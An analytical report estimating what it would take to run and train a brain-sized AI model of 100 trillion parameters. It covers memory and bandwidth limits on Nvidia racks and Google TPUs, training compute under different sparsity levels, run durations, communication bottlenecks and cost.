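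The Decoder's version is closer to what the developers claimed. BaGuaLu is software for training models, not a model. Its developers reported a speed of more than 10^18 FLOP per second with a model of 14.5 trillion parameters, and claimed only that the system could train one with 174 trillion. No useful model of that larger size appears to have been trained with it.

A model can also reach 100 trillion parameters while needing very little computation. Recommender systems, which choose the videos or advertisements to show each person, store a short list of numbers for every user, every video and many combinations of the two. *Persia* (Lian, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) describes software for training such systems at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, and reports tests on Google's cloud with up to 100 trillion parameters. The stored lists can make up more than 99.99% of a recommender's parameters,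 which at that scale would leave fewer than 10 billion for the neural network that makes the predictions.

The system looks up only the few lists it needs for each prediction, so making the table larger adds almost no work. Lian and colleagues could therefore keep most of the model in the memory of ordinary servers and use GPUs for the small network. Their test model was brain-sized by total parameters, but most of those parameters were in the table. The network was much smaller than GPT-3, and nobody would expect the model to come close to human intelligence.

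The word "trained" can hide these differences. *Will a 100 trillion parameter deep learning model be trained before 2026?* (Barnett, 2020) was posted on the forecasting site Metaculus in February 2020. It resolved as "Yes" in March 2022, when the largest language models that developers had reported training were only about a tenth of that size. The answer presumably rested on a recommender or a system test. A narrower Metaculus question, *Will a dense machine learning model with at least 100 trillion parameters* (2023), followed in January 2023 and excluded recommenders and mixture-of-experts models. Forecasters at one point put the chance of such a model before 2026 at 28%.

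### Simulating 100 trillion synapses

Neuroscientists have also filled supercomputers with brain-sized networks, but to simulate the brain rather than to train AI. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. They used brain scans to decide how many neurons to put in each region and how densely to connect the regions. The simulation tracked the spikes between neurons in a healthy brain at rest and in one with epilepsy.

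The full run used 18,432 nodes with 11.2 million processor cores. Each node has 576 GB of memory, including 64 GB of HBM. The whole-brain simulation needed at least 4,608 nodes, which together have about 2.7 PB of memory, more than the training state of a brain-sized AI model would take up.

The simulation ran at 24.4 × 10^15 FLOP per second, about 1% of the peak speed of those 18,432 nodes. It mostly fetched synapse data scattered across memory and did a little arithmetic on each synapse. A run took about 48 minutes of computation. Feng and colleagues don't say how much brain activity this covered, so we can't tell how much slower than a real brain it was.

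A run took roughly 7 × 10^19 FLOP, enough to train a dense brain-sized model on about 120,000 tokens, the length of one novel.

CerebroSim also does not learn, because it updates the state of its neurons over time but never changes its synapse strengths. Feng and colleagues drew those strengths at random from a normal distribution and left out learning because they thought too little was known about how synapses change across the whole brain.

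Fixed, random synapses also don't have to be stored. Like Izhikevich's earlier simulation, CerebroSim can recreate a synapse whenever a spike reaches it by giving a random-number generator the same starting number each time. In a test on a small part of the brain, this and a more compact index reduced memory use to 22% of the original amount. A trained model's parameters can't be regenerated this way because their values depend on the data the model has learned from.

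The number of synapses is also a poor guide to how much hardware a simulation needs. Lu and colleagues simulated 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 GPUs. A 2025 simulation of a mouse's cortex had 26 billion synapses, less than a thousandth as many, but it modeled each neuron in much more physical detail and used 145,728 nodes of Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer.

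## Memory needed to run it

A finished brain-sized model with 100 trillion total parameters takes up 50 TB at 4 bits per parameter, compared with 1,600 TB for its training state. But those 50 TB have to fit on a small group of closely linked chips, because each user is waiting for the next word. All the sizes below count total parameters.

### Why speed depends on memory

A model handles a request in two phases. It first reads the prompt, and it can process all the prompt's tokens together because they are available from the start. It then writes its answer one token at a time, since each token depends on those before it. For each token it writes, the chips fetch the weights from HBM but do little arithmetic with them, so they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. The two phases therefore suit different hardware. MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Unveils AI Agent Servers and SpaceX Orbital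 Computing Platform at GTC* (2026) reports a partnership in which Nvidia's chips would read the prompt and machines from Cerebras would handle other parts of the work.

Companies answer many requests at once so that the chips can read a weight from memory once and use it for every request in the batch. Batching largely cancels the advantage that a mixture-of-experts model might have here. One token uses only a few experts, but a large batch uses nearly all of them, so the chips still read almost all the parameters at each step.

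Each request also needs memory for its own KV cache, where the model stores intermediate results for every token in the conversation so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for each new token. The cache grows with the length of the conversation, and the chips have to read it at each step along with the weights. Nesov estimates that the cache needed per token grows no faster than the square root of the active parameters. A model with 100 times the active parameters would then need at most ten times the cache for the same conversation.

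Slow generation would also delay training. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning to improve a model's reasoning. The model attempts a problem, a program or another model grades the attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to good grades. The model has to finish each attempt before it can be graded. An attempt of 100,000 tokens takes 21 minutes at 80 tokens per second but 14 hours at 2 tokens per second, so a brain-sized model that ran at the lower speed would be hard to improve as well as hard to sell.

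### How Nesov derives a size limit

In 2026, Nesov calculated how large a model can be before it generates text too slowly. His unit is the scale-up system, a group of chips linked fast enough to serve one model almost as a single machine. This was an eight-chip server for Nvidia's H100 and is a 72-chip rack design called Oberon for its successors.

The chips in a scale-up system split every layer and read their shares at the same time. A model too big for one system can run on several in a pipeline, with different layers on each. A request then passes through the systems one after another, so a longer pipeline can hold a larger model but doesn't read it any faster for an individual request.

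The calculation starts with the time it takes to read all the memory in a system. HBM comes in stacks of memory chips. In a GB200 rack, each stack holds 24 GB and delivers 1 TB per second, so reading a full stack takes 24 ms. All the stacks work in parallel, so reading the whole rack takes the same time. The later GB300 has taller stacks that hold 36 GB at the same bandwidth, which raises the time to 36 ms. For Rubin, the generation Nvidia began shipping in 2026, Nesov gives 36 GB per stack at 2.75 TB per second, or 13 ms.

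Nesov then sets a target of 80 tokens per second for each request. A model can produce more than one token per pass through its layers if a predictor that uses little compute guesses the next few tokens and the full model checks them all at once. He assumes that each pass yields three tokens, so the model has to complete a pass every 37.5 ms (3 ÷ 80 seconds).

He gives half of the memory to the weights and half to the caches. In a pipeline of N systems, a request waits while each system reads all its weights, which takes half of a full read every time. Each system also reads the caches of the requests it is currently handling, but these are only 1/N of the total, so over the whole pipeline they add up to one more half. If T is the time for a full read:

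time per pass = (N + 1) × T ÷ 2

For this to stay within 37.5 ms, N + 1 can be at most 75 ms divided by T. For GB200 racks, that is 75 ÷ 24, or 3.1, which allows a pipeline of two racks. GB300 racks have more memory, but reading it all takes longer, so they allow only one. Rubin racks allow four.

A 4-bit parameter takes up half a byte, and the weights get half of a pipeline's HBM, so the pipeline can hold one parameter per byte of HBM. Two GB200 racks with just under 14 TB each can serve a model with up to about 27 trillion parameters.

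The table gives Nesov's limits. Its last two columns apply his formula to a brain-sized model.

| System | HBM per system | Time for a full read | Longest pipeline at 80 tokens per second | Largest model, total parameters | Systems needed for 100 trillion | Top speed with 100 trillion, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server | 0.64 TB | 20 ms | 2 | 1.3 trillion | 157 | 2 |
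| GB200 rack | 14 TB | 24 ms | 2 | 27 trillion | 8 | 28 |
| GB300 rack | 20.7 TB | 36 ms | 1 | 20 trillion | 5 | 28 |
| Rubin rack (Oberon) | 20.7 TB | 13 ms | 4 | 83 trillion | 5 | 77 |
| Rubin Ultra rack (Kyber) | 110 TB | 13 ms | 4 | 442 trillion | 1 | 230 |

Real systems would be slower because chips also spend time on arithmetic and on sending data to each other, which Nesov leaves out. He suggests that a system with a theoretical limit of 80 tokens per second might reach 60. If a model needs 8 bits per parameter to work well, all his size limits fall by half.

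The H100 row shows that the scale-up system matters more than the number of chips. The 157 servers have 1,256 chips, more than three times as many as five Rubin racks, but a brain-sized model running on them would write more slowly than people read.

### A brain-sized model on Rubin racks

Nesov assumes that companies need about a year after a system's release to install enough of it, so he assigns the Rubin limit of 83 trillion parameters to 2027. That limit is below the 100 trillion parameters of a brain-sized model only because he counts whole racks and requires 80 tokens per second. Four Rubin racks complete a pass in 32.5 ms, which would allow 92 tokens per second. A fifth rack provides enough memory for 100 trillion parameters but raises the time to 39 ms and lowers the speed to 77 tokens per second. Few users would notice the difference between 77 and 80.

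Since Nesov made his estimate, Nvidia has lowered Rubin's specifications. According to TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*, the company edited its product page in September 2026 without an announcement. The page now lists 19.2 TB per second of memory bandwidth for each chip, down from 22, while capacity is still 288 GB. Reading all of a chip's memory therefore takes 15 ms, so four racks only just reach 80 tokens per second and five reach 67. Nvidia also cut the speed of the links between chips by 17%, which Nesov's formula doesn't cover. Its engineers agree that memory limits text generation, but argue that efficient software matters more than peak bandwidth.

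Even 67 tokens per second is about twelve times reading pace. An operator could reach 71 tokens per second by using four Rubin racks, where the 50 TB of weights would fill 60% of the memory and a pass would take about 42 ms. This would reduce the space for caches from 54 TB to 33 TB, so the racks would have to serve fewer users at once or limit the length of conversations.

AMD's competing rack, Helios, has slightly better specifications on paper. Hardwareluxx's *Für Vera Rubin*, a German report on the same changes, lists Helios with 31 TB of HBM and 1,670 TB per second of bandwidth, compared with 1,400 TB per second for the Rubin rack. By Nesov's method, a pipeline of three Helios racks could serve 93 trillion parameters at his target speed. If the weights took up slightly more than half the memory, the same three racks could run a brain-sized model at up to 78 tokens per second. TechRadar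 cautions that neither company's figures come from benchmarks.

Changing Nesov's other assumptions affects the result more than adding a fifth rack does. At 40 tokens per second, the limit for Rubin racks with the reduced bandwidth would be 187 trillion parameters. If each pass yielded two tokens instead of three, the limit at 80 tokens per second would fall to 41 trillion. Both speeds are plausible for a product, and the number of tokens per pass depends on how predictable the text is.

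Older racks could also run a brain-sized model at up to 28 tokens per second, which is slow for long reasoning but five times reading pace. OpenAI may already have accepted a similar compromise with GPT-4.5, which it released before large racks were available. Nesov guesses that GPT-4.5 had about 7 trillion parameters. He calculates that a model of that size could have written at most 44 tokens per second on five servers with eight B200 chips each. If GPT-4.5 was faster, he says, it may have been smaller.

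All of this assumes that operators use a pipeline. DeepSeek has instead spread the experts in each layer of a model across many servers, so that they all read memory at the same time and adding servers increases the speed. But the servers have to exchange data twice per layer, over connections slower than those inside a rack. A model with 100 layers would make 200 exchanges per pass, which leaves less than 0.2 ms for each even if everything else took no time. Nesov doubts that the largest models could maintain a good speed this way, but he doesn't rule it out. If someone makes it work, his limits would matter much less.

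### Kyber racks and the memory shortage

Kyber, Nvidia's planned rack for its Rubin Ultra chips, would remove the problem. It connects 144 chips, twice as many as Oberon. Nesov expects it to have 110 TB of memory, so one rack would hold the weights of a brain-sized model and 60 TB of caches.

Nvidia had planned its Kyber rack for 2027, but in July 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that it had slipped to 2028 because one of the rack's circuit boards was hard to build (The Next Web, *Nvidia’s Kyber AI rack slips to 2028*). *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026) adds that Nvidia had also dropped a stopgap after customers objected, which left the company without a proven way to link Rubin Ultra chips in groups larger than an Oberon rack.

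Nvidia replied that its roadmap was "intact". *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact* (Tu, 2026) reported this as a denial and quoted suppliers in Taiwan who expected little effect on Nvidia's chips. But the chips could arrive on time and go into older racks even if Kyber is late. Later that month, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised "giant amounts" of Rubin hardware but didn't address the delay (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*). Huang resigned in November. His interim successor, Colette Kress, then said that the roadmap was on track (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). Neither Huang's promise nor Kress's assurance settles whether Kyber will ship in 2027 or 2028.

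Nesov had dated the limit of 442 trillion parameters to 2028, allowing a year for installation. If SemiAnalysis is right, the date moves to 2029, and companies using Nvidia's hardware would have to run a brain-sized model on pipelines of smaller racks until then.

Nvidia has also announced scale-up systems that span several racks, including NVL576 for Rubin Ultra and NVL1152 for the following generation, Feynman (Patel, Xie and Nishball 2026, *Nvidia*). If 576 is the number of chips, and each has as much memory as an ordinary Rubin chip, the smaller system would have 166 TB. Given the trouble with Kyber, either system may arrive late.

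Rubin Ultra may have less memory than the 768 GB per chip that Nesov assumed. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra* (2026) relays a report that Nvidia has tested versions with 192 GB and 256 GB because it fears it won't be able to buy enough HBM. Some of these versions use fewer stacks, and some use the older HBM4 instead of the planned HBM4E. According to earlier reports, Nvidia had abandoned a design with four processor dies per chip and would use two. Wang (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise*, reports a move from stacks of 12 memory chips to stacks of eight. This is consistent with the 192 GB version, since eight stacks of eight HBM4 chips, at 3 GB each, hold 192 GB.

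A Kyber rack with 192 GB per chip would have only 28 TB, a quarter of what Nesov expected. The reduction would matter less than its size suggests, because shorter memory stacks also take less time to read. At the speed Nvidia now lists for Rubin, reading a 24 GB stack takes 10 ms. Nesov's formula then allows a pipeline of six racks, which could serve a model with 166 trillion parameters. A brain-sized model would need four racks and could generate up to 120 tokens per second. If Kyber didn't arrive and the same chips went into Oberon racks, the model would need eight racks and could reach 67 tokens per second, the same as on five ordinary Rubin racks.

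Bandwidth therefore matters more than capacity here. With shorter stacks, operators need more racks, but the model doesn't slow down much. Using fewer stacks does slow it, because each one adds bandwidth. Tom's Hardware also reports that one Nvidia customer said memory per chip was not a top concern, and this may be part of the reason.

The shortage behind these changes will probably last for years. Tom's Hardware cites a report that the three main producers, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, have sold all the HBM they can make through 2027. The chief executive of SK Hynix expects the shortage to be worst in 2027 and supply to stay tight through 2030. Nvidia has been buying ahead, and by November its commitments to suppliers had reached $390 billion. Shilov attributes the latest increase mainly to memory contracts.

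Reports differ on how far the shortage has delayed Rubin. In Taiwan, 聯合新聞網's *後黃仁勳時代 GPU平台推進出現雜音 輝達VR傳延後放量牽動台鏈* relayed industry talk in November that a lack of HBM4 has pushed large-scale shipments from the end of 2026 into the first half of 2027, and that the GB300 is still the main product. Nvidia's figures suggest that production is already large. Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion in the quarter that ended in October, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026), and MarketBeat reports that Nvidia is making more than 1,000 racks a month. Both accounts could be true if Nvidia had planned to make even more. The Taiwanese report relies on unnamed sources, and Nvidia has an interest in making production sound healthy.

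At five racks per copy, 1,000 racks a month would be enough for 200 copies of a brain-sized model. The shortage is therefore unlikely to stop a company from running such a model, but it raises the price and limits how many copies are available for users and reinforcement learning. Companies also need these racks for smaller models, which can serve more people with the same memory.

### Google's TPU pods

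Nesov's limits come from Nvidia's hardware, but Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and connects them with fast links in groups called pods. A pod can have many more chips and far more memory than a 72-chip rack, which reduces or removes the need for a pipeline.

By Nesov's method, a single system can run a brain-sized model at 80 tokens per second if it has at least 100 TB of memory and can read all of it within 37.5 ms. Every Nvidia system in the table, even the slow GB300, can already read its own memory in that time, but the current racks don't have enough memory. About 350 chips in one group would have enough if each had 288 GB, as a Rubin chip does.

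The links could still slow a pod down. Nvidia's racks use switches, so any chip can send data to any other in one step. Google has traditionally connected each TPU to a few neighbors, so data for a distant chip has to pass through others. This suits some ways of dividing a model better than others, and mixture-of-experts models are difficult because any token may need an expert on any chip. An operator can keep each exchange within part of the pod, but then loses some of the benefit of the pod's size. Nesov's formula leaves out communication time, so it can show that a large pod has room for a brain-sized model but not how fast the model would run.

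Other companies can use these chips too. Google rents them to cloud customers and has begun to sell whole systems, which contributed to the 103% growth of its cloud revenue in the third quarter of 2026, as Observer reports. Nesov counts a gigawatt of TPUs in the capacity Anthropic is adding in 2026. According to The Next Web, Kyber's delay gives Google and AMD a rare opening. That seems right for very large models, since a company with TPU pods doesn't have to wait for Kyber. The limit of 83 trillion parameters for 2027 applies at most to developers who depend on Nvidia's racks, and even they could exceed it by accepting a slightly slower model.

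## Computing time and cost of training

A brain-sized model would take about 1.6 × 10^28 to 1.2 × 10^30 FLOP to train, depending on how many of its 100 trillion parameters are active.

Pretraining takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, so the total compute also depends on the number of tokens. Developers usually start from the compute-optimal number, and the table uses common estimates of it.

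| Version of a model with 100 trillion total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens per active parameter | Training tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 100 trillion | 20 | 2,000 trillion | 1.2 × 10^30 FLOP |
| 8x sparsity | 12.5 trillion | 120 | 1,500 trillion | 1.1 × 10^29 FLOP |
| 30x sparsity | 3.3 trillion | 240 | 800 trillion | 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP |

Going from the dense version to 30x sparsity cuts the active parameters by a factor of 30 but the training tokens by a factor of only 2.5, because a sparser model needs more tokens for each active parameter. Compute therefore falls by a factor of 75. All three figures assume that developers can find enough data, which is doubtful.

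### Where the token ratios come from

The ratio of 20 comes from research that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, known as Chinchilla after the model they trained. They trained models of different sizes on a fixed compute budget. A model that is too small can't make full use of the data, and one that is too large uses up the budget before it has trained on enough data. The best size lies in between, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter according to Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024). Training Chinchilla took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, and the dense brain-sized model would take two million times as much.

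The optimal ratio of training tokens to parameters may be higher for larger runs. Nesov reads Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 as showing an optimum of about 40 tokens per parameter at 4 × 10^25 FLOP. At that ratio, the dense version would need 2.4 × 10^30 FLOP.

The ratios for the sparse versions come from adjusting this figure of 40 using work from Apple. Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, trained mixture-of-experts models in which up to 98% of the experts were inactive for any given token. For the same compute, sparser models made better predictions. The best sparse models had more total parameters than the best dense ones but fewer active parameters, so each token took less compute and the models could train on more tokens. Nesov estimates from their charts that the optimal number of tokens per active parameter is three times the dense figure at 8x sparsity, or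 120, and six times at 30x, or 240.

The largest budget Abnar and colleagues used was 10^21 FLOP. A brain-sized model with 30x sparsity would take 16 million times as much, and one with 8x sparsity 110 million times as much. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) reports new training runs in which more sparsity again raised the optimal number of total parameters, lowered the optimal number of active ones and reduced the error at each of five budgets. These results make the direction of the effect fairly secure, but not the values of 120 and 240 at 10^28 FLOP. Nesov expects the ratio to stay somewhat stable "merely on priors".

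Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume instead that a sparse model needs 20 tokens for each of its total parameters. All three versions would then train on 2,000 trillion tokens, which raises the compute to 1.5 × 10^29 FLOP at 8x sparsity and 4 × 10^28 at 30x. They list this as an open question. The figures for the sparse versions could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

### How long the runs would take

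An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP per second in BF16. Nesov expects companies to train even their largest models in FP8, an 8-bit number format. In FP8, an Nvidia Blackwell chip (the generation in the GB200 rack) performs about 5 × 10^15 FLOP per second, and a Rubin chip 17.5 × 10^15. A gigawatt can power about 290,000 Rubin chips or 400,000 Blackwell chips, roughly the number of Blackwell chips at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas. The table assumes that training runs at 40% of the chips' top speed.

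| System | FLOP per second at 40% utilization | Dense | 8x sparsity | 30x sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | 4 × 10^19 | 950 years | 89 years | 13 years |
| One gigawatt of Blackwell | 8 × 10^20 | 48 years | 4.5 years | 7.6 months |
| Five gigawatts of Rubin | 1.0 × 10^22 | 3.7 years | 4.2 months | 18 days |

The Blackwell row works out as follows:

Speed: 400,000 chips × 5 × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.4 = 8 × 10^20 FLOP per second

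Dense: 1.2 × 10^30 ÷ (8 × 10^20) = 1.5 billion seconds, or 48 years

8x sparsity: 1.1 × 10^29 ÷ (8 × 10^20) = 140 million seconds, or 4.5 years

30x sparsity: 1.6 × 10^28 ÷ (8 × 10^20) = 20 million seconds, or 7.6 months

The first row shows the training time for Darklight's cluster of 100,000 H100s, which he did not calculate. The cluster has more than enough memory for a dense brain-sized model, but training one would take 950 years. Even at 30x sparsity, training would take 13 years.

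These times also depend on the number format. Using FP8 on H100s would halve the times in the first row. If such a large model needed BF16, the times would double on Blackwell and increase 4.4-fold on Rubin. The dense run on Rubin would then take 16 years, and the run at 30x sparsity would take 80 days.

### Comparison with past and planned runs

According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, the largest known training run was for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025 and used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A brain-sized model would take 32 times as much compute at 30x sparsity, 225 times as much at 8x and 2,400 times as much if it were dense.

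Companies may have trained larger models without disclosing the compute they used. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a 2025 article in the AI news publication Transformer, reported that Epoch AI analyst Josh You expected no new pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP before 2027. Both are outside estimates, and either could be right. If Nesov is right, a brain-sized model with 30x sparsity would take only about 12 times as much compute as the largest model already trained.

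Nesov has also estimated how much compute a leading company could use for pretraining in each year up to 2031. He puts the power available for the company's own use at 1 to 2 gigawatts at the end of 2025, 3 to 4 a year later and 10 at the end of 2027. For later years he follows SemiAnalysis's forecast of global AI computing capacity, which gives the company 17, 28 and 40 gigawatts at the ends of 2028, 2029 and 2030. For most years, he assigns a quarter to a third of this power to one three-month run at 40% utilization.

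| Year of model | Power for pretraining | Chips | Pretraining compute, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 20 megawatts | A100 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| 2024 | 50 megawatts | H100 | 2 × 10^26 |
| 2025 | 150 megawatts | H100 | 6 × 10^26 |
| 2026 | 300 megawatts | H100 or Amazon's Trainium 2 | 1.3 × 10^27 |
| 2027 | 1 gigawatt | Blackwell | 6 × 10^27 |
| 2028 | 3 gigawatts | Blackwell | 2 × 10^28 |
| 2029 | 5 gigawatts | Rubin | 8 × 10^28 |
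| 2030 | 7 gigawatts | Rubin | 1 × 10^29 |
| 2031 | 11 gigawatts | Feynman | 2.2 × 10^29 |

On this schedule, companies have enough compute for the version with 30x sparsity in 2028. The version with 8x sparsity slightly exceeds the 2030 budget but fits within the 2031 budget. The dense version would need more than five times the 2031 budget. The early rows are based on rumors and known sites, but the later ones depend on companies building data centers they have not yet paid for. The 2031 row also depends on Nesov's guess about the speed of Feynman.

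Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4x to 6x. Five more years at that rate would take the largest run from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025 to 1.6 × 10^30 FLOP in 2030, enough to train the dense version. At 4x a year, the largest run would reach 5 × 10^29 FLOP, which is not enough.

Nesov's figure for 2030 is 16 times lower than the extrapolation at 5x a year, because he has compute growing by only about 2.8x a year from 2025. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training runs, which can't keep getting longer indefinitely. It expects growth in compute to slow when they stop, perhaps after 2027. Without that third, 5x a year becomes about 2.9x, close to Nesov's rate. Growth also depends on how much companies are willing to spend, which is why Epoch AI varies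 investment in the largest run between its conservative and aggressive scenarios for 2030. The 5x trend is therefore not a reliable forecast for the whole decade.

### Why companies don't train for several years

A company could in principle train the 8x version on one gigawatt of Blackwell in four and a half years. But a competitor could wait two years, install one gigawatt of Rubin, which is about 2.5 times as fast, and finish the same run in another 1.8 years. The competitor would finish eight months earlier and could also use any better training methods developed in the meantime.

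Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run* turns this into a general argument about the best time to start. Suppose a company must finish by a fixed date, and the computing speed it can buy grows at a steady rate g. A run that starts T years before the deadline has T years to compute but uses hardware that is T years older, so:

compute by the deadline ∝ T × e^(−gT)

This is highest when T = 1/g. If only hardware improves, doubling in value for money about every two and a half years, the best length is 3.55 years. Better algorithms and growing budgets increase g and so shorten the best run. *The Longest Training Run* estimates a best length of less than 1.2 years for a company that can upgrade its hardware during the run and less than 3 months for one that can't. These estimates are probably too high, partly because uncertainty also pushes developers towards shorter runs.

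*Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* tests this argument against actual training runs. The lengths of those runs are consistent with every limit except the shortest, but the data don't support the theory of how developers choose run lengths. In a reply on the same page, a defender of the argument accepted that developers mostly weigh further improvement against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. He still expected a limit of about a year to roughly hold, as long as hardware and algorithms keep improving at their recent pace.

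Training runs for notable models have become 1.2x longer each year since 2010, according to Epoch AI, but they remain well below that limit. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 in 90 to 100 days. Only three options in the table of durations fit within one year: 30x sparsity on one gigawatt of Blackwell, and either sparse version on five gigawatts of Rubin. Only 30x sparsity on Rubin fits within three months.

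Long runs are also hard to operate. Lockwood (2026), who supported the training of a very large model at Microsoft, reports in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* that new chips fail in ways nobody has seen before, so specialists have to watch the system day and night. He knows few people who would do it twice. Training can also go wrong late and leave the model useless, and a company would rather lose a few hours of work than several weeks. Lockwood's data from a couple dozen production runs suggest that developers now prefer to train for hours or days. However, those runs were of moderately sized models and may be a poor guide to what the few companies that could attempt a brain-sized one would do.

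### Moving data between chips

A company can add chips to shorten a training run, but the chips have to exchange data constantly. Each training step processes a batch of tokens and then updates the parameters. The next step can't begin until the update is finished, and within a step each layer has to wait for the one before it.

These waits set a minimum duration for a run. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that one matrix multiplication, including communication, takes at least 9 microseconds. A model with 100 blocks of layers needs four multiplications in sequence for each block, two in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, so a step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds. With batches of 4 million tokens, the dense brain-sized model would need 500 million steps to process its 2,000 trillion tokens. The run would therefore take at least 1.8 million seconds, or about 21 days, no matter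 how many chips the company has.

In practice, bandwidth becomes a problem much sooner. As a company spreads a model over more chips, each chip does less arithmetic for every byte it sends or receives, and spends more time waiting. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated three-month runs on H100s and found that utilization drops below 80% of what a single chip can sustain once a run exceeds 2 × 10^28 FLOP for dense models or 7 × 10^28 for sparse ones. The 30x version is below the sparse threshold, and the 8x version is somewhat above it. The dense version is 60 times the dense threshold.

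In their formula, the threshold rises with the square of the run's length, because a longer run needs fewer chips at a time and allows a larger model. To train the dense version efficiently, a company would therefore have to run almost 50 million H100s for about two years, which is longer than the limit in *The Longest Training Run*. Shortening the run would require more chips, which would lower utilization because of the limits on communication.

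Newer hardware relaxes this limit. Fast links connect only the eight chips inside one H100 server, but Blackwell and Rubin racks extend them to 72 chips. If such links connected every H100 in a cluster, the threshold for dense models would be 4 × 10^29 FLOP in three months, and the dense version would take about five months to train.

Batch size matters at least as much. Larger batches mean fewer steps and more work to share among the chips, but beyond some size they stop making training more efficient. Nobody outside the leading companies knows what that size is for very large models. Meta trained Llama 3 with batches of 16 million tokens, four times the size that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph usually assume. With the same number of layers, the larger batch size alone would raise their threshold 16-fold. Under their most optimistic assumption about batch size, the threshold would be 3 × 10^33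 FLOP, far more than a brain-sized model needs. They warn that their estimates are very sensitive to such choices, so a training run above their thresholds might have problems but isn't necessarily impossible.

Batch size also determines whether a company can spread the run over several sites, which it may have to do if no single site has enough power. After each step, the sites have to combine their gradients, which take up 100 TB for a brain-sized model in 8-bit numbers. With batches of 120 million tokens, the 7.6-month run at 30x sparsity would take a step every 3 seconds, and sending 100 TB in that time requires about 270 terabits per second. A pair of optical fibers can carry 30 to 70 terabits per second, so four to nine pairs would be enough, and cables over land have hundreds. With batches of 4 million tokens, a step would take a tenth of a second, and the same exchange would need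 more than a hundred pairs.

### Cost of the chips

Gigawatt-years, the power a system draws multiplied by the time it runs, are one way to compare the cost of these runs. Two independent figures suggest that a gigawatt-year costs up to about $20 billion.

The first is a rental price. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph cite $3.50 per hour for an H100 in September 2024. A gigawatt can power about 670,000 H100s, which would cost $20 billion to rent for a year at this price. The second comes from Anthropic's spending. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the company spent just under $10 billion on computing from July to September 2026, or nearly $40 billion a year. If it had 2 to 3 gigawatts at the time, which fits Nesov's estimates, it paid $13 to $20 billion per gigawatt-year. The table uses $20 billion throughout, although a gigawatt of Rubin may cost somewhat more than a gigawatt of older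 chips.

| System | Dense | 8x sparsity | 30x sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 143 gigawatt-years, $2.9 trillion | 13 gigawatt-years, $270 billion | 1.9 gigawatt-years, $38 billion |
| Blackwell | 48 gigawatt-years, $950 billion | 4.5 gigawatt-years, $89 billion | 0.63 gigawatt-years, $13 billion |
| Rubin | 19 gigawatt-years, $375 billion | 1.8 gigawatt-years, $35 billion | 0.25 gigawatt-years, $5 billion |

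A brain-sized model is affordable at 30x sparsity. Training it would cost about a third of what Anthropic now spends on compute in a year if done on Blackwell, and about an eighth if done on Rubin. On Blackwell, the version with 8x sparsity would cost more than two years' spending, and on Rubin it would cost most of a year's. Even on Rubin, the dense version would cost more than nine years' spending.

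These comparisons will change quickly if budgets keep growing. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023, and Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is now growing 4x a year, compared with 3x for OpenAI. At either rate, $35 billion would become an ordinary expense within a couple of years, but nobody can sustain such growth for long. The dense version is also limited by power, since training it in three months would take 75 gigawatts of Rubin hardware, almost twice the 40 gigawatts that Nesov expects a leading company to have at the end of 2030.

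The figures in the table cover only the final pretraining run. Developers first test their methods in many smaller experiments. According to Transformer, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas has called these essential before a company commits to a long run. Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining, and by 2025 its cost was approaching that of pretraining. The whole project could therefore cost at least twice as much as the table shows.

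### Cost of withholding chips from other work

A company that trains a very large model can't use the same chips to serve customers or run experiments. Josh You estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. A training run of 10^27 FLOP would have occupied about half of them for three months, which he said "would be pretty irresponsible". By one estimate, OpenAI needed 44% of its compute to serve users, so the run would have taken nearly all the rest.

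A brain-sized model with 30x sparsity would put a company in a similar position today. Training it in three months would take about 2.5 gigawatts of Blackwell, or 63% to 85% of the 3 to 4 gigawatts that Nesov expects a leading company to have at the end of 2026. If the company had 10 gigawatts a year later, the same run would take a quarter of them. The version with 8x sparsity would need 7 gigawatts of Rubin, or a quarter of what he expects at the end of 2029.

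The rental price in the table already includes some of this cost, because a company that owns its chips could rent them out. The company loses more if it has to turn away its own customers. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's gross margin on Opus 4.6 is about 70%. At that margin, $13 billion of computing time could support about $42 billion in sales, if the demand existed.

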